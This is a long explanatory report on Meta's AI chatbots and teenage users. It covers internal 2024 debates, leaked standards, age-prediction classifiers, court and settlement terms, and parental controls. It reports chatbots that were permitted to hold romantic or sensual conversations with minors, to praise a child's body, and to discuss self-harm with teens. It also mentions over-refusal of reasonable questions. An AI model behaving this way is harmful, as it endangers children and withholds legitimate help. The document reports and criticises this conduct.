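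Meta could produce a better estimate. It could draw a random sample of chats from accounts that it knows or believes belong to teenagers, have trained reviewers mark the sexual or dangerous ones, and publish their share along with the sample size. A random sample could include messages that Meta's filters missed, which a count of the messages they caught would leave out. Teenagers who gave adult birthdays when they signed up would still be hard to include.

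The Journal, Reuters and the red-teamers all did their testing before October 2025, when Meta described the limited group of characters still open to teenagers. Their results do not show how that group behaved, and those were the characters teenagers lost access to in the pause.

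## How Meta set its chatbot rules for minors

Some of the replies testers got from Meta's chatbots broke the company's rules, but others were allowed. Until August 2025, Meta's written standards allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta's safety staff and executives had argued about sex, romance and parental controls in early 2024, a few months before AI Studio opened, and part of that argument is now public.

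How Meta set these rules became public through New Mexico's lawsuit against the company. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained internal emails and messages through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. He cited them in a filing that came out on January 26, 2026, three days after Meta announced the pause. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) carries Reuters' report on the filing. Zuckerberg wrote none of the cited messages, so they show his views only as colleagues described them.

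### The objections of early 2024

In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a plan that would let adults create romantic characters representing people under 18. He did not think it "advisable or defensible" to build and market such a product. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block these characters because "it sexualizes minors." Davis objected to what the product would depict, even though no child would take part in the chats.

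In February, an employee whose name is blacked out in the filing passed on Zuckerberg's views. Zuckerberg reportedly wanted to block AI companions from having sexually "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using "U18 AIs for romance purposes."

According to a summary of a February 20 meeting, however, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to present its approach in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship" and to be "less restrictive than proposed." He also wanted to "allow adults to engage in racier conversation on topics like sex."

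In March, two employees discussing the outcome wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots and that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18. One of them recalled having "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off," but the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted, "stating Mark decision."

Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, also thought the company's approach to sexualized companions was unwise. In an email that Reuters did not date, he worried that teenagers might come to use the companions mainly for sexual interactions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for," he asked, adding that a backlash was inevitable.

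Other accounts of Zuckerberg's attitude that year fit the meeting summary. Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that he had scolded product managers for being too cautious in releasing digital companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on their account, which appears in one of the articles on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the page for a 2026 prize the two reporters won for covering Meta. The Wall Street Journal had also reported that Zuckerberg wanted looser safeguards, but Engadget noted that a spokesperson denied that Meta had overlooked protections for young people.

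The complaint about boring chatbots points to a conflict between changing the subject and keeping people engaged. A companion that keeps changing the subject is less enjoyable to talk to, and Meta was measuring its characters by how much people used them. Zuckerberg also saw a large market for them. In an April 2025 podcast interview, he argued that most people have far fewer friends than they would like, and that chatbots would probably add to human relationships without replacing them.

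### What the messages show about Zuckerberg

According to Reuters' headline, Zuckerberg blocked "curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors." The headline conflates sexually explicit chats with minors, romantic chats with minors, and adults' romances with characters that represent minors. The evidence about his position differs for each.

Zuckerberg reportedly favoured blocking explicit chats with minors, at least for younger teenagers. The reported message gives no age at which the block would end, so it clearly applied to a 13-year-old but may not have applied to a 17-year-old. His wish for "racier conversation" concerned adults. Reuters reported in its opening sentence, more carefully than in its headline, that he approved giving minors access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Approving access despite that warning is different from approving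 the behaviour.

Reuters quotes no statement by Zuckerberg on romantic chats with minors, even second-hand. The nearest evidence is the March exchange about romance chatbots for users under 18. It seems unlikely that staff were building these against Zuckerberg's wishes, since he had discussed the restrictions with them weeks earlier. The request for fewer restrictions also suggests they were not. But the published part of the summary omits what staff had proposed, so it is unclear whether he rejected a ban on romance for teenagers or something else.

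Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with Sinha and Davis about adults and under-age characters, but the Journal still found such characters on Meta's platforms a year later. This evidence suggests that the company failed to do what its chief executive had asked.

The refusal of parental controls is probably the most damaging part of the filing, but the evidence for it is hearsay. One employee told another what the generative AI leaders had said about a decision by Zuckerberg. Those leaders had an interest in ending the argument and may have overstated his view. However, the employee's account is consistent with the product Meta released, which parents still could not turn off 19 months after the exchange.

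### Meta's reply

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture." The criticism has some force, because the state chose these passages to support its case and they came out a week before the trial began. Any large company with a risky product will have emails from people who opposed parts of it. The emails also show that Meta employed people to raise objections and that those people felt able to do so.

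Stone's best argument was that even the documents the state selected clearly show Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs should not be available to younger users, and that adults should not be able to create under-age AIs for romantic purposes. He was right on both points. The February message counts against citing the filing as proof that Zuckerberg wanted sexually explicit chatbots for children.

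But Stone's published comments did not address romance between chatbots and teenagers, and his phrase "younger users", like the original message, is unclear about older teenagers. He also did not deny that Zuckerberg had refused parental controls. In a separate statement to Engadget, Meta said parents had "long been able to see" whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, but the employees had wanted parents to be able to stop the chats.

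If the selection is misleading, Meta could publish the rest of the exchange, starting with the proposal that Zuckerberg found too restrictive.

### The standards that Reuters published

Meta's written rules had become public five months before these messages, on August 14, 2025, when Reuters published two articles based on an internal document titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards." The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which behaviour the employees and contractors who built and trained Meta's chatbots should treat as acceptable. The rules applied to both the Meta AI assistant and the characters. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reports that, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

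Much of the document consisted of sample requests with acceptable and unacceptable responses. If a user asked for a picture of a topless Taylor Swift covering herself with her hands, for example, the chatbot could deflect the request with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

The standards did not require replies to be "ideal or even preferable," and they generally allowed whatever they did not prohibit. One example allowed a chatbot to tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because Meta had no rule requiring accurate information. If reviewers treat a reply as acceptable, they have no reason to mark it as a violation, and training gives the model no signal to avoid it.

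The table shows some of the document's limits on content involving children. The news summary *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reported the limit on sexual role-play, and Reuters reported the others.

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a child | Romantic or sensual talk | Describing sexual actions to the child during role-play |
| Description of a child | Remarks on the child's attractiveness | For a child under 13, language that presents the child as sexually desirable |
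| Image of children fighting | A boy punching a girl in the face | A realistic picture of one small girl impaling another |

In one example of an acceptable "romantic" reply to a minor, the chatbot led the user to a bed. In another, it admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. Meta's staff had written the second example even though the company does not allow eight-year-olds on its platforms.

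The rule against presenting children as sexually desirable applied only to those under 13. The passages that Reuters published contain no equivalent rule for users aged 13 to 17, the minors Meta allowed to use its services. The ban on describing sexual actions covered them, but Meta's own examples show how close a chatbot could come to breaking it.

The standards also did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting in-person meetings, according to the second article that The Pulitzer Prizes republished. Current and former employees told Reuters that the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on increasing engagement. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, argued that across the industry, the surest way to keep people using a product is to exploit their wish to be seen and affirmed.

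Social media companies usually answer for how they handle their users' posts, but these rules covered what Meta's own software could write to a child. Evelyn Douek, who studies online speech regulation at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that the law on this was unsettled, but that producing such material was clearly morally different from letting a user post it.

The standards may also affect how to interpret the red-teaming results that NYU Tandon summarized, because Meta still allowed romance with children when it ran those tests. If the testers used the standards, they would have counted a romantic reply to a 14-year-old as a pass. Markey (2025) asked Meta that September whether its red-teamers used the document and how staff had produced and approved it.

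### Was it an error?

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages on children after Reuters asked about them that August. Stone told Reuters that the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies." He said Meta's policies already prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors, as well as content that sexualized children, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. The company would not share the revised document. A representative gave Engadget a somewhat different explanation, describing the passages as hypotheticals and not actual policy.

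The passages may have been included by mistake. In a 200-page document, examples can accumulate without anyone checking them against the general policy, and a senior lawyer may approve it without reading every page. Reuters did not report who wrote the passages or when.

But the rest of the evidence makes a drafting mistake seem unlikely. The standards permitted romantic conversation but banned descriptions of sexual actions, so someone had apparently considered where to set the limit. In March 2024, employees had discussed romance chatbots for users under 18. After the Journal's investigation in April 2025, Meta gave teenagers a version of the assistant that stopped at kissing, which is roughly what the standards described.

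Two weeks after Stone's statement, another Meta spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, acknowledged to TechCrunch that the chatbots had been able to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and potentially inappropriate romance in ways that Meta had considered appropriate, Zeff reported. So the passages were probably a mistake only in the sense that Meta came to regret them.

### The interim rules of August 2025

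Otway announced interim changes in late August. Meta would train its models to avoid those four subjects with teenagers and direct them to expert help instead. It would also limit teenagers to "a select group of AI characters for now," in the words Zeff quoted. She said the updates were already in progress and more lasting ones would follow.

In Engadget's *Meta is re-training its AI so it won't discuss self-harm*, Otway said that Meta had built in protections for teenagers "from the start," including safe responses on self-harm, and called the new measures "an extra precaution." That is hard to reconcile with her admission to TechCrunch, since Meta would have little need to retrain a model that already handled these subjects well.

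Avoiding a subject can also keep teenagers from getting useful answers. A girl who asks how to help a friend who has stopped eating may get only a referral, and Common Sense Media had already criticized the assistant for refusing reasonable questions. The new rule also couldn't prevent every unwanted reply, because training only makes such replies less likely.

It was also not entirely clear how much romantic talk Meta had banned. TechCrunch's phrase, "potentially inappropriate romantic conversations," left room for some, whereas The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025) describes a ban on all romantic or sexualized content. Read strictly, the wider ban could stop a chatbot from advising a 15-year-old on how to ask someone to a dance.

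The limit on characters was easier to check. The Decoder reported that teenagers would lose access to personas such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl" and could talk only to characters focused on education and creativity. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes a narrower measure, a block on characters that other users had designed for sexual role-play. To maintain a list of blocked characters, Meta has to find each bad one while users keep making more, whereas a list of approved characters keeps new ones closed to teenagers until Meta adds them. Otway's "select group" and the limited group that Mosseri and Wang described in October both suggest a list of approved characters.

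Meta still had to remove "Step Mom" in late August, which further suggests that the April block on AI Studio was incomplete. Teenagers could perhaps still reach some user-made characters in other ways, such as through a search or a shared link.

### From choice to a pause

In early 2024, Meta let users aged 13 and over chat with its characters and gave parents no way to prevent it. Some staff had argued unsuccessfully for a control that would let each family turn the characters off. The January 2026 pause was the opposite of "choice and non-censorship" for teenagers, and it was stricter than the control those staff had wanted because it applied even to teenagers whose parents were happy for them to continue.

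In one respect, though, the pause was narrower than those employees' request for a way to "turn GenAI off," which, taken literally, would have included the assistant that Meta left available.

The pause applied only to teenage users, so it also did not stop adults from having romantic chats with under-age characters, which Sinha had objected to in January 2024. In August 2026, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to prevent such chats in that state, along with romantic or sexualized chats between its chatbots and anyone under 18.

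## How Meta identifies teenagers who say they are adults

The January pause and the New Mexico order both apply to users under 18, including those who claimed to be adults when they signed up. Meta relies on age prediction to find these users. This software estimates a user's age from account data and behaviour, regardless of the birthday the user gave.

### The clues

According to *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI* (Ortutay, 2026), the software checks the text of an Instagram account for clues such as posts about school or a birthday party. It also uses which posts someone likes, comments on or lingers over, who their friends are, and what time of day they log in. Log-in times are useful because a person who is always offline during school hours may well be at school.

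Each clue is weak by itself because it can also appear on an adult's account. A father might write "happy 15th!" under a photo of his child, and a nurse on day shifts is offline during school hours.

Meta also searches for children under 13, whom it does not allow on Instagram or Facebook. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) describes software that reads posts, comments, bios and captions for signs of age, such as a school grade. Meta was extending it to Reels, live video and Facebook groups. In some countries the software also examines photos and videos, which helps with accounts that contain little text. Meta presented this visual analysis as a way to find children under 13, so it is unclear whether the company also uses it to find older teenagers.

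Meta has changed how it describes the visual analysis. Ortutay quotes a Meta post that gave "height or bone structure" as examples of visual cues. The current version of the May 2026 post has a very similar passage without those words, and Meta added a correction on July 31 stating that the software uses no biometric data and does not identify anyone. It is unclear from these edits whether Meta also changed the software.

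### From clues to a flag

Meta has described the clues but not the model that combines them. Engineers generally train this kind of software, called a classifier, on accounts whose owners' ages they know, perhaps from ID checks. The classifier learns how much more common each clue is among teenagers than among adults, and uses those differences to calculate the probability that each other account belongs to a teenager.

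In a hypothetical example, 5% of the accounts with adult birthdays belong to teenagers, so the odds that any one of them does are 1 to 19. If an account mentions being in tenth grade, and such mentions are 20 times as common among teenagers as among adults, the odds become 20 to 19, or a probability of about 51%. If most of the account's friends are also teenagers, and this is four times as common among teenagers as among adults, the odds rise to 80 to 19, or about 81%, provided the two clues are independent. In practice clues overlap, since people who write about tenth grade tend to have friends in tenth grade, and a good classifier allows for this.

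Someone at Meta then has to choose a threshold, the probability above which Meta treats an account as a teenager's. Meta would flag this account at a threshold of 70% but not at 90%. The choice depends on how Meta weighs missing a teenager against inconveniencing an adult, and the classifier can't determine that.

The training data can also be unrepresentative. If engineers train the classifier mostly on data from teenagers who gave their real birthdays, it may be less accurate for those who lied, since they have more reason to keep their school and age out of their posts.

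### What happens to a flagged account

Meta moves users it suspects are teenagers into Teen Accounts, and under the pause they also lose access to the AI characters. It deactivates the account of anyone it suspects is under 13, and deletes the account unless the owner proves their age.

Meta has introduced the Teen Account switch gradually. After the US test in April 2025, it extended the system to Instagram in the UK, Canada and Australia. In May 2026, Meta wrote that it had switched "millions of accounts". That month it began expanding the system to Instagram in Brazil and the 27 EU countries and to Facebook in the US, with Facebook in the UK and the EU planned to follow in June. On November 9, 2026, it announced a worldwide expansion on Instagram. *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts* (Holt, 2026) reported that Meta would also use the technology more on Facebook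 and Threads.

In January 2026, Mosseri and Wang promised to stop suspected teenagers from using the characters "globally," but Meta's automatic switch to Teen Accounts then covered only Instagram in four countries. A 15-year-old in Berlin who had given Meta an adult's birthday could have kept using the characters for months afterwards, as could one in Ohio who used Facebook. Meta may have run a separate check for the characters, though it described none in either announcement. The expansions of the automatic switch also left out WhatsApp.

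### How a wrongly flagged adult appeals

During the 2025 test, adults whom Meta had mistaken for teenagers could change their settings and keep an adult account, according to Engadget's *Meta is using its AI age-detection tech to shuffle more young users* and Meta's *Working With Parents and New Technology to Enroll More Teens* (2025). The reliability of this option depends on the proof of age it requires, because a teenager who lied at sign-up can lie again if a user's word is enough.

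Meta asks users for proof of age if it suspects they have misrepresented it, for example by changing their birthday from under 18 to over 18. They can show an identity document, which Meta promises to delete within 30 days, or record a video selfie for Yoti, a company whose software estimates age from a face.

Ruchica S (2026), in *Instagram’s AI Thinks You’re a Teen. How Do You Prove It Wrong?*, advises adults who received a notice in the app to start by following its instructions for confirming their age. Someone whose listed birthday is already correct can report the mistake through Instagram's support hub. Correcting a birthday and challenging a classification are separate procedures, which could easily confuse an adult who gave the right date years ago.

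Face estimates can also be wrong. The gaming company Roblox told reporters that its system was accurate to within one or two years for people aged about 5 to 25. Such a system can tell a 12-year-old from a 25-year-old, but it can mistake a 17-year-old for an adult or a 19-year-old for a minor. Ortutay adds that some experts doubt how reliable these tools are for women and for some racial and ethnic groups, so adults in those groups may have more trouble appealing.

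### How often the flags are right

Three measures describe a classifier's mistakes, and people often confuse them.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of teenagers that the classifier flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of adults that it correctly leaves alone.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged accounts that really belong to teenagers.

A classifier can catch most teenagers and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000,000 accounts claim to belong to adults and that 5% of them, or 50,000, belong to teenagers. A classifier with 80% sensitivity catches 40,000 of the teenagers and misses 10,000. If its specificity is 95%, it also wrongly flags 5% of the 950,000 adults, or 47,500. Only 40,000 of its 87,500 flags are right, a precision of 46%.

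More than half of the flagged people would be adults, even though the classifier judges 95% of adults correctly. The reason is that adults outnumber teenagers by 19 to 1 in this group. If *p* is the share of teenagers among the accounts, then:

precision = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

If only 1% of the supposed adults are teenagers, the same classifier's precision falls to 14%. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that Facebook is far less popular with adolescents than Instagram. If teenagers are also rarer among Facebook's supposed adults, a threshold that works tolerably on Instagram would wrongly flag a much higher proportion of adults among the people it identifies as teenagers on Facebook.

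The next table shows what happens when Meta moves the threshold. All its numbers are invented, and the middle row repeats the example above.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Adults wrongly flagged | Teenagers caught | Teenagers missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 9,500 (1%) | 30,000 | 20,000 | 76% |
| Middle | 80% | 47,500 (5%) | 40,000 | 10,000 | 46% |
| Low | 95% | 142,500 (15%) | 47,500 | 2,500 | 25% |

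Lowering the threshold from high to middle wrongly flags about four more adults for each extra teenager caught, but lowering it from middle to low wrongly flags nearly 13 more for each.

Whether that is too many depends on what happens to the adults Meta flags. Losing chatbot personas for a week is a small loss, but being moved into a Teen Account also limits an adult's messages and content. Meta could therefore justify a lower threshold for blocking the characters than for moving someone into a Teen Account. Meta did not indicate in its announcement of the pause how strong the suspicion has to be.

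### The accuracy figures on record

Meta's posts include counts but no error rates. The "millions of accounts" that Meta moved into Teen Accounts were flagged as belonging to teenagers, but an unknown share belonged to adults. Meta also wrote that, in its tests, AI models reviewed reports of underage users more accurately than human reviewers did, but it gave no numbers.

The most specific figures are limits that Meta must meet in future under a settlement of August 26, 2026, over claims that its platforms harmed young users. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, at up to $17.1 billion. New Mexico is not a party.

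The settlement requires Meta to assess the age of every Facebook and Instagram user in those places within a year. It also caps the share of minors whom a method may wrongly pass as adults. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the agreement, reproduced the clauses:

| Method | Deadline | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available commercially | One year | 3% | 10% |
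| Meta's own | One year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own | Two years | 5% | 10% |

The agreement calls these errors "false positives" because it treats the check as a test for adulthood. These are the missed teenagers described above, so a 14% limit means a sensitivity of at least 86%. The classifier in the invented example has a sensitivity of 80%, so it would fail. The limits are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who are harder to tell from adults.

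The percentages exclude "method circumvention," meaning cases where minors trick the check. If a 15-year-old passed by having an older brother face the camera instead, that would presumably not count as an error, even though Meta had let a teenager through.

EFF also points out that the agreement sets no limit on how many adults Meta may misclassify as minors. Meta only has to offer them a conspicuous way to appeal and give them a timely decision with reasons. This gives Meta an incentive to lower the threshold, since it can meet the limits on missed minors by flagging more people of all ages. Even with annual testing, a result like the bottom row of the invented table would comply with the agreement.

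### How teenagers get around the checks

The simplest way for teenagers to get around the pause is to give a false birthday, but many teenagers with adult accounts may never have claimed to be adults. A ten-year-old who wants to join Instagram has to claim to be at least 13. If she says she is 13, Meta's records will list her as an adult when she is really 15.

Lies about age have long been common. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that at a Los Angeles trial in February 2026, a lawyer confronted Zuckerberg with an internal document that put the number of Instagram users under 13 at four million in 2015. According to the document, 30% of American children aged 10 to 12 used the app.

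A teenager can also keep two accounts, one with their real birthday for parents to see and another with an adult's birthday. The second may have no posts and few friends, which leaves the classifier little text to analyze. Meta can look for links between the two, and the settlement requires it to tell supervising parents about suspected secondary accounts.

Under the settlement, Meta must treat most users as teenagers if it has not assessed their age within 14 days of joining. In the meantime, they get default protections. Someone who opened a new account every two weeks might avoid the full teenage restrictions, although Meta must also work to discourage evasion.

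Teenagers who borrow an adult's account are even harder to identify. If a 14-year-old uses her mother's Facebook account, the birthday, the identity document and most of the history really are an adult's. Age prediction estimates one age per account, so it may miss an hour of the daughter's chats each evening among the mother's posts. The settlement requires Meta to monitor accounts for behaviour suggesting that a user has got around an earlier check, and to demand a new one. But the mother could pass that check too, and her daughter could keep using the account.

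Age prediction doesn't work on people who use a chatbot without an account, because they have no history to examine. This matters less for Meta's AI characters than for general chatbots, because people mostly used the characters through private messages, which require an account. A teenager who lost access to the characters could still use another company's chatbot on the open web.

There is no public data on how many teenagers use each of these routes. An anonymous survey asking teenagers what birthday they have on their accounts would be an inexpensive way to start finding out.

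### What the New Mexico court decided about age

In August 2026, the New Mexico court described age verification as "the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents," because Meta has to know both who is over 13 and who is over 18. Meta can be wrong about who is over 18 when a teenager poses as an adult or when an adult poses as a teenager to meet teenagers.

The court considered it much easier to establish whether someone is at least 18 than whether they are at least 13. People near 18 often have a driver's licence or passport, a history of purchases and years of online activity, so Meta can estimate their age or they can prove it with little effort. Children near 13 usually have none of these.

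US privacy law makes it harder to identify users under 13. COPPA forbids a company from knowingly collecting personal information from children under 13 without notifying their parents and getting consent, and the rules under it count passive online tracking as collection. In the court's view, COPPA therefore restricts the data from 12-year-olds that engineers need to train a classifier to recognize a 12-year-old's account. The court also concluded that it could not order Meta to ask children for personal data or track them, even to check their age.

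Early in 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, had issued a policy of not pursuing companies in certain cases when they collect data to determine age. The court did not think this solved the problem. The policy creates no rights, and the agency can change it.

New Mexico had asked for much stronger checks. One proposal would have required the youngest users to get identification or have a judge determine their age. The court rejected this as unworkable and also thought that heavy demands on Meta alone would move children to other platforms. The court had no power over app stores or phone companies, which might know users' ages. It noted that the UK, the EU and Australia had acted through legislation.

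So the court adopted Meta's own proposal, which it called "far from ideal or sufficient." Meta must:

- keep improving its age prediction in New Mexico and try to build, within two years, a model dedicated to finding children under 13;
- ask people whom it predicts to be under 13 for proof of age, and mark their accounts for deletion if they provide none within 30 days;
- check profiles, images, posts and comments for admissions that contradict the stated age;
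- review the friends of anyone it removes for being under 13;
- make underage accounts easier to report and create a reporting portal for schools;
- offer a timely appeal to users who say it estimated their age wrongly.

Meta must make "reasonable best efforts in light of COPPA limitations" to produce a working under-13 model, so it could fail to produce one and still comply.

The court said it could not make Meta request personal data from children, but then ordered Meta to request proof of age from users it believes to be children. Perhaps the difference is that Meta had volunteered to request that proof.

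The most important provision for the AI characters requires Meta to treat a user as under 18 if it believes the user is a minor but cannot estimate a precise age, until the user proves otherwise. Putting the burden of proof on the user is sensible if missing a teenager does more harm than misclassifying an adult. But the rule applies only once Meta "believes" that someone is a minor, and the court set no probability for that belief, so Meta still chooses the threshold.

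The settling states gave up their own child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs to train an under-13 model, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. The clauses that EFF published let Meta keep that data only to develop and test the model, and bar it from using the data for advertising. New Mexico's judge could not have protected Meta from other states' claims. The settling states' promise presumably does not bind the Federal Trade Commission.

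### The European Commission's findings

On April 29, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Instagram and Facebook were in breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on large online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), children under 13 could sign up with a false birth date, and Meta had no effective way of checking it.

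The Commission also criticised how Meta handled reports of underage users. People needed up to seven clicks to reach the reporting form, which did not fill in their details automatically. Meta often did not follow up properly, and the reported child could keep using the service without any check. The Commission cited evidence that roughly 10% to 12% of children under 13 in the EU use Instagram or Facebook, and said this evidence contradicted Meta's risk assessment.

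These findings are preliminary, and Meta has the right to examine the file and reply. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. On May 5, six days after the findings, Meta announced simpler reporting and the extension of its teen detection to the EU. Work on that scale takes longer than six days, so the findings can hardly have prompted all of it.

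The Commission examined children under 13 and the pause concerns users aged 13 to 17, but both groups can get past Meta's age rules by entering a false birthday that goes unchecked. The ten-year-olds whom Meta failed to detect in 2021 were 15 in 2026, and some of their accounts listed them as adults.

### The privacy objection

Stronger checks require Meta to learn more about everyone, including adults who have never used an AI character. EFF's main complaint about the settlement is that all users must undergo age estimation while adults gain nothing from it. The group has also warned that age checks link people's offline identities to their online activity, and that companies can leak or misuse the data. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, welcomed more control for families but told Fortune (2026) that the agreement would "subject all users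 to invasive age assurance."

The agreement's terms partly support EFF's worry. Meta must delete data it collected solely for age checks within "a reasonable period of time," which the agreement does not define, and may keep some technical records for longer to detect evasion. A mother in Bremen told DW that she could not imagine Meta deleting the data.

Meta replies that age prediction spares most people from showing a document, and that its visual analysis is not facial recognition. The reply has some merit, because Meta already holds the posts, friend lists and login times that the software examines, so a prediction mostly puts old data to a new use. But documents and face scans give Meta or its contractors new, sensitive data, and lowering the threshold sends more adults to that second stage. In the invented example, going from the middle threshold to the low one adds 95,000 adults.

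Someone other than Meta could also check users' ages. The Commission has developed a blueprint for an age verification app meant to confirm that a person is old enough without revealing who they are. If the app works as intended, the objection about linking identity to activity would no longer apply. People without suitable documents could still have trouble using it.

Meta would prefer app stores to verify ages and pass them on, and it wrote that 88% of US parents support this. Zuckerberg took a similar position in his testimony at the Los Angeles trial. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg, faced with an email in which Clegg had called Meta's age limits "unenforced (unenforceable?)," said that app developers have trouble verifying ages and that device makers should be responsible for it. A single check would spare people from proving their age to every app, but it would also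 move the cost and the blame from Meta to Apple and Google. Google has objected that the plan leaves out desktop computers, may not work for preinstalled apps, and fails on devices that families share. On a shared tablet, the app store would report the parent's age even when a 14-year-old was using the app.

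## The parental controls and topic limits Meta promised and delivered

Meta lets parents make some decisions about chatbots for users it has identified as teenagers. On October 17, 2025, Mosseri and Wang explained how this would work. By December 2026, Meta had delivered what they promised for the Meta AI assistant, but not the new controls for AI characters, which teenagers still could not use.

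### The October 2025 plan

Under the plan, parents would be able to turn off their teenager's one-to-one chats with AI characters altogether or block only particular characters. They would also get topic insights, a summary of the subjects their teenager had raised with the characters or the assistant, but would not see the conversations themselves.

Some Meta employees had asked for a parental off switch in early 2024. The switch Meta planned would let parents turn off the AI characters but not the AI assistant (Ortutay, 2025).

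These controls required parental supervision, so the characters would have stayed on for any teenager whose parents had not set it up. To block individual characters, a parent would also have needed to know which ones the teenager talked to and what was wrong with each.

### What Meta said was already in place

Mosseri and Wang also listed protections that they said already existed, including the limited group of characters, which excluded romance. Meta had designed the characters to avoid "age-inappropriate discussions" of self-harm, suicide and disordered eating. Parents who used supervision could limit time in the app to as little as 15 minutes a day.

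The time limit covers everything in the app, including chats with AIs, so a parent who sets it to curb a teenager's chatbot habit also cuts the teenager's time for looking at friends' photos.

Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states adds a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which teenagers can turn off only with a parent's permission. Meta (2026) wrote that the limit would exclude direct messaging so that teenagers could stay in touch with friends and family. Teenagers can also message the assistant in these apps. Meta's reason for excluding direct messaging does not apply to those chats, but Meta did not explain whether they would count towards the two hours.

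In January 2026, *Meta to Suspend Teen AI Character Access Globally* reported that the new characters would have built-in parental controls and give age-appropriate responses. Meta had already announced the controls in October, and had said then that its AIs already gave age-appropriate responses. Its January update did not set a narrower list of topics for the new characters. If the new characters keep to education, sports and hobbies, teenagers will get back roughly what they lost, plus the parental controls that were missing.

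### The film-rating standard

Meta uses film ratings as a general guide to what its AIs may tell teenagers. Mosseri and Wang said an AI should not give a reply that would feel out of place in a film suitable for a 13-year-old. Meta began applying this standard in October 2025, in English, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

In early coverage, eWeek's *Meta Rolls Out New AI Parental Controls Amid Rising Concerns* described Teen Accounts as restricting content "to PG-13 standards." PG-13 is a rating from the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the major American studios, so a parent could easily have concluded that the association had some part in Meta's system.

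On April 16, 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association (MPA), Meta added a clarification to the October post. Meta said that it had not worked with the MPA on its settings, and that the MPA was neither rating content on Instagram nor endorsing the settings. Meta said it had drawn on the MPA's public guidelines and on feedback from parents. It now refers to "13+" ratings and acknowledges that its moderation systems "are not the same as a movie ratings board."

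A ratings board watches a film before children see it, but nobody can review a chatbot's replies in advance, because the model writes a new one each time. Meta has called the standard a "goal" and has published no figures on how often its AIs meet it.

Film ratings also judge what appears on the screen, while much of the worry about chatbots concerns the user's relationship with them. A chatbot, unlike a film, can remember that a teenager wanted to lose weight and bring it up the next day. Many films for 13-year-olds contain a love story, so Meta needs a separate rule against romantic chats with teenagers. In its July 2026 post, Meta listed that rule alongside a refusal to give teenagers recipes for alcoholic drinks.

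A year later, Meta had still not introduced the standard everywhere. The Japanese technology site CoRRiENTE reported on October 6, 2026 that Meta planned to bring it to Japan soon (*Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に*, 2026).

### Topic insights in April 2026

The first of the promised controls arrived in April 2026. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) announced an "Insights" tab for parents who supervise a teenager on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram. The tab opened first in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil. The release was wider than the October plan, which had started with Instagram and left out Brazil.

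Parents see a list of the topics their teenager raised with the assistant in that app over the past seven days, such as "School" or "Travel." Any question can add a topic if the software has enough text to classify it, even if the assistant refused to answer. Parents do not see what the teenager wrote or what the assistant replied. Teenagers can see the same list.

The topics are very broad. Meta lists 16 on its help page and shows at most ten at a time, without explaining which ones it leaves out when a teenager discusses more. Each topic has sub-topics, but Meta displays all of them even if the teenager raises only one. "Health and Well-being" covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery, so a question about a sore knee and a question about pills produce the same entry, and a parent could mistake one for the other.

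Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking* points out that a sensitive subject such as self-harm still appears on the parent's dashboard when the assistant refuses to discuss it. But the dashboard shows only a broad heading, such as "Health and Well-being," so a parent can't tell that the assistant refused anything, or why.

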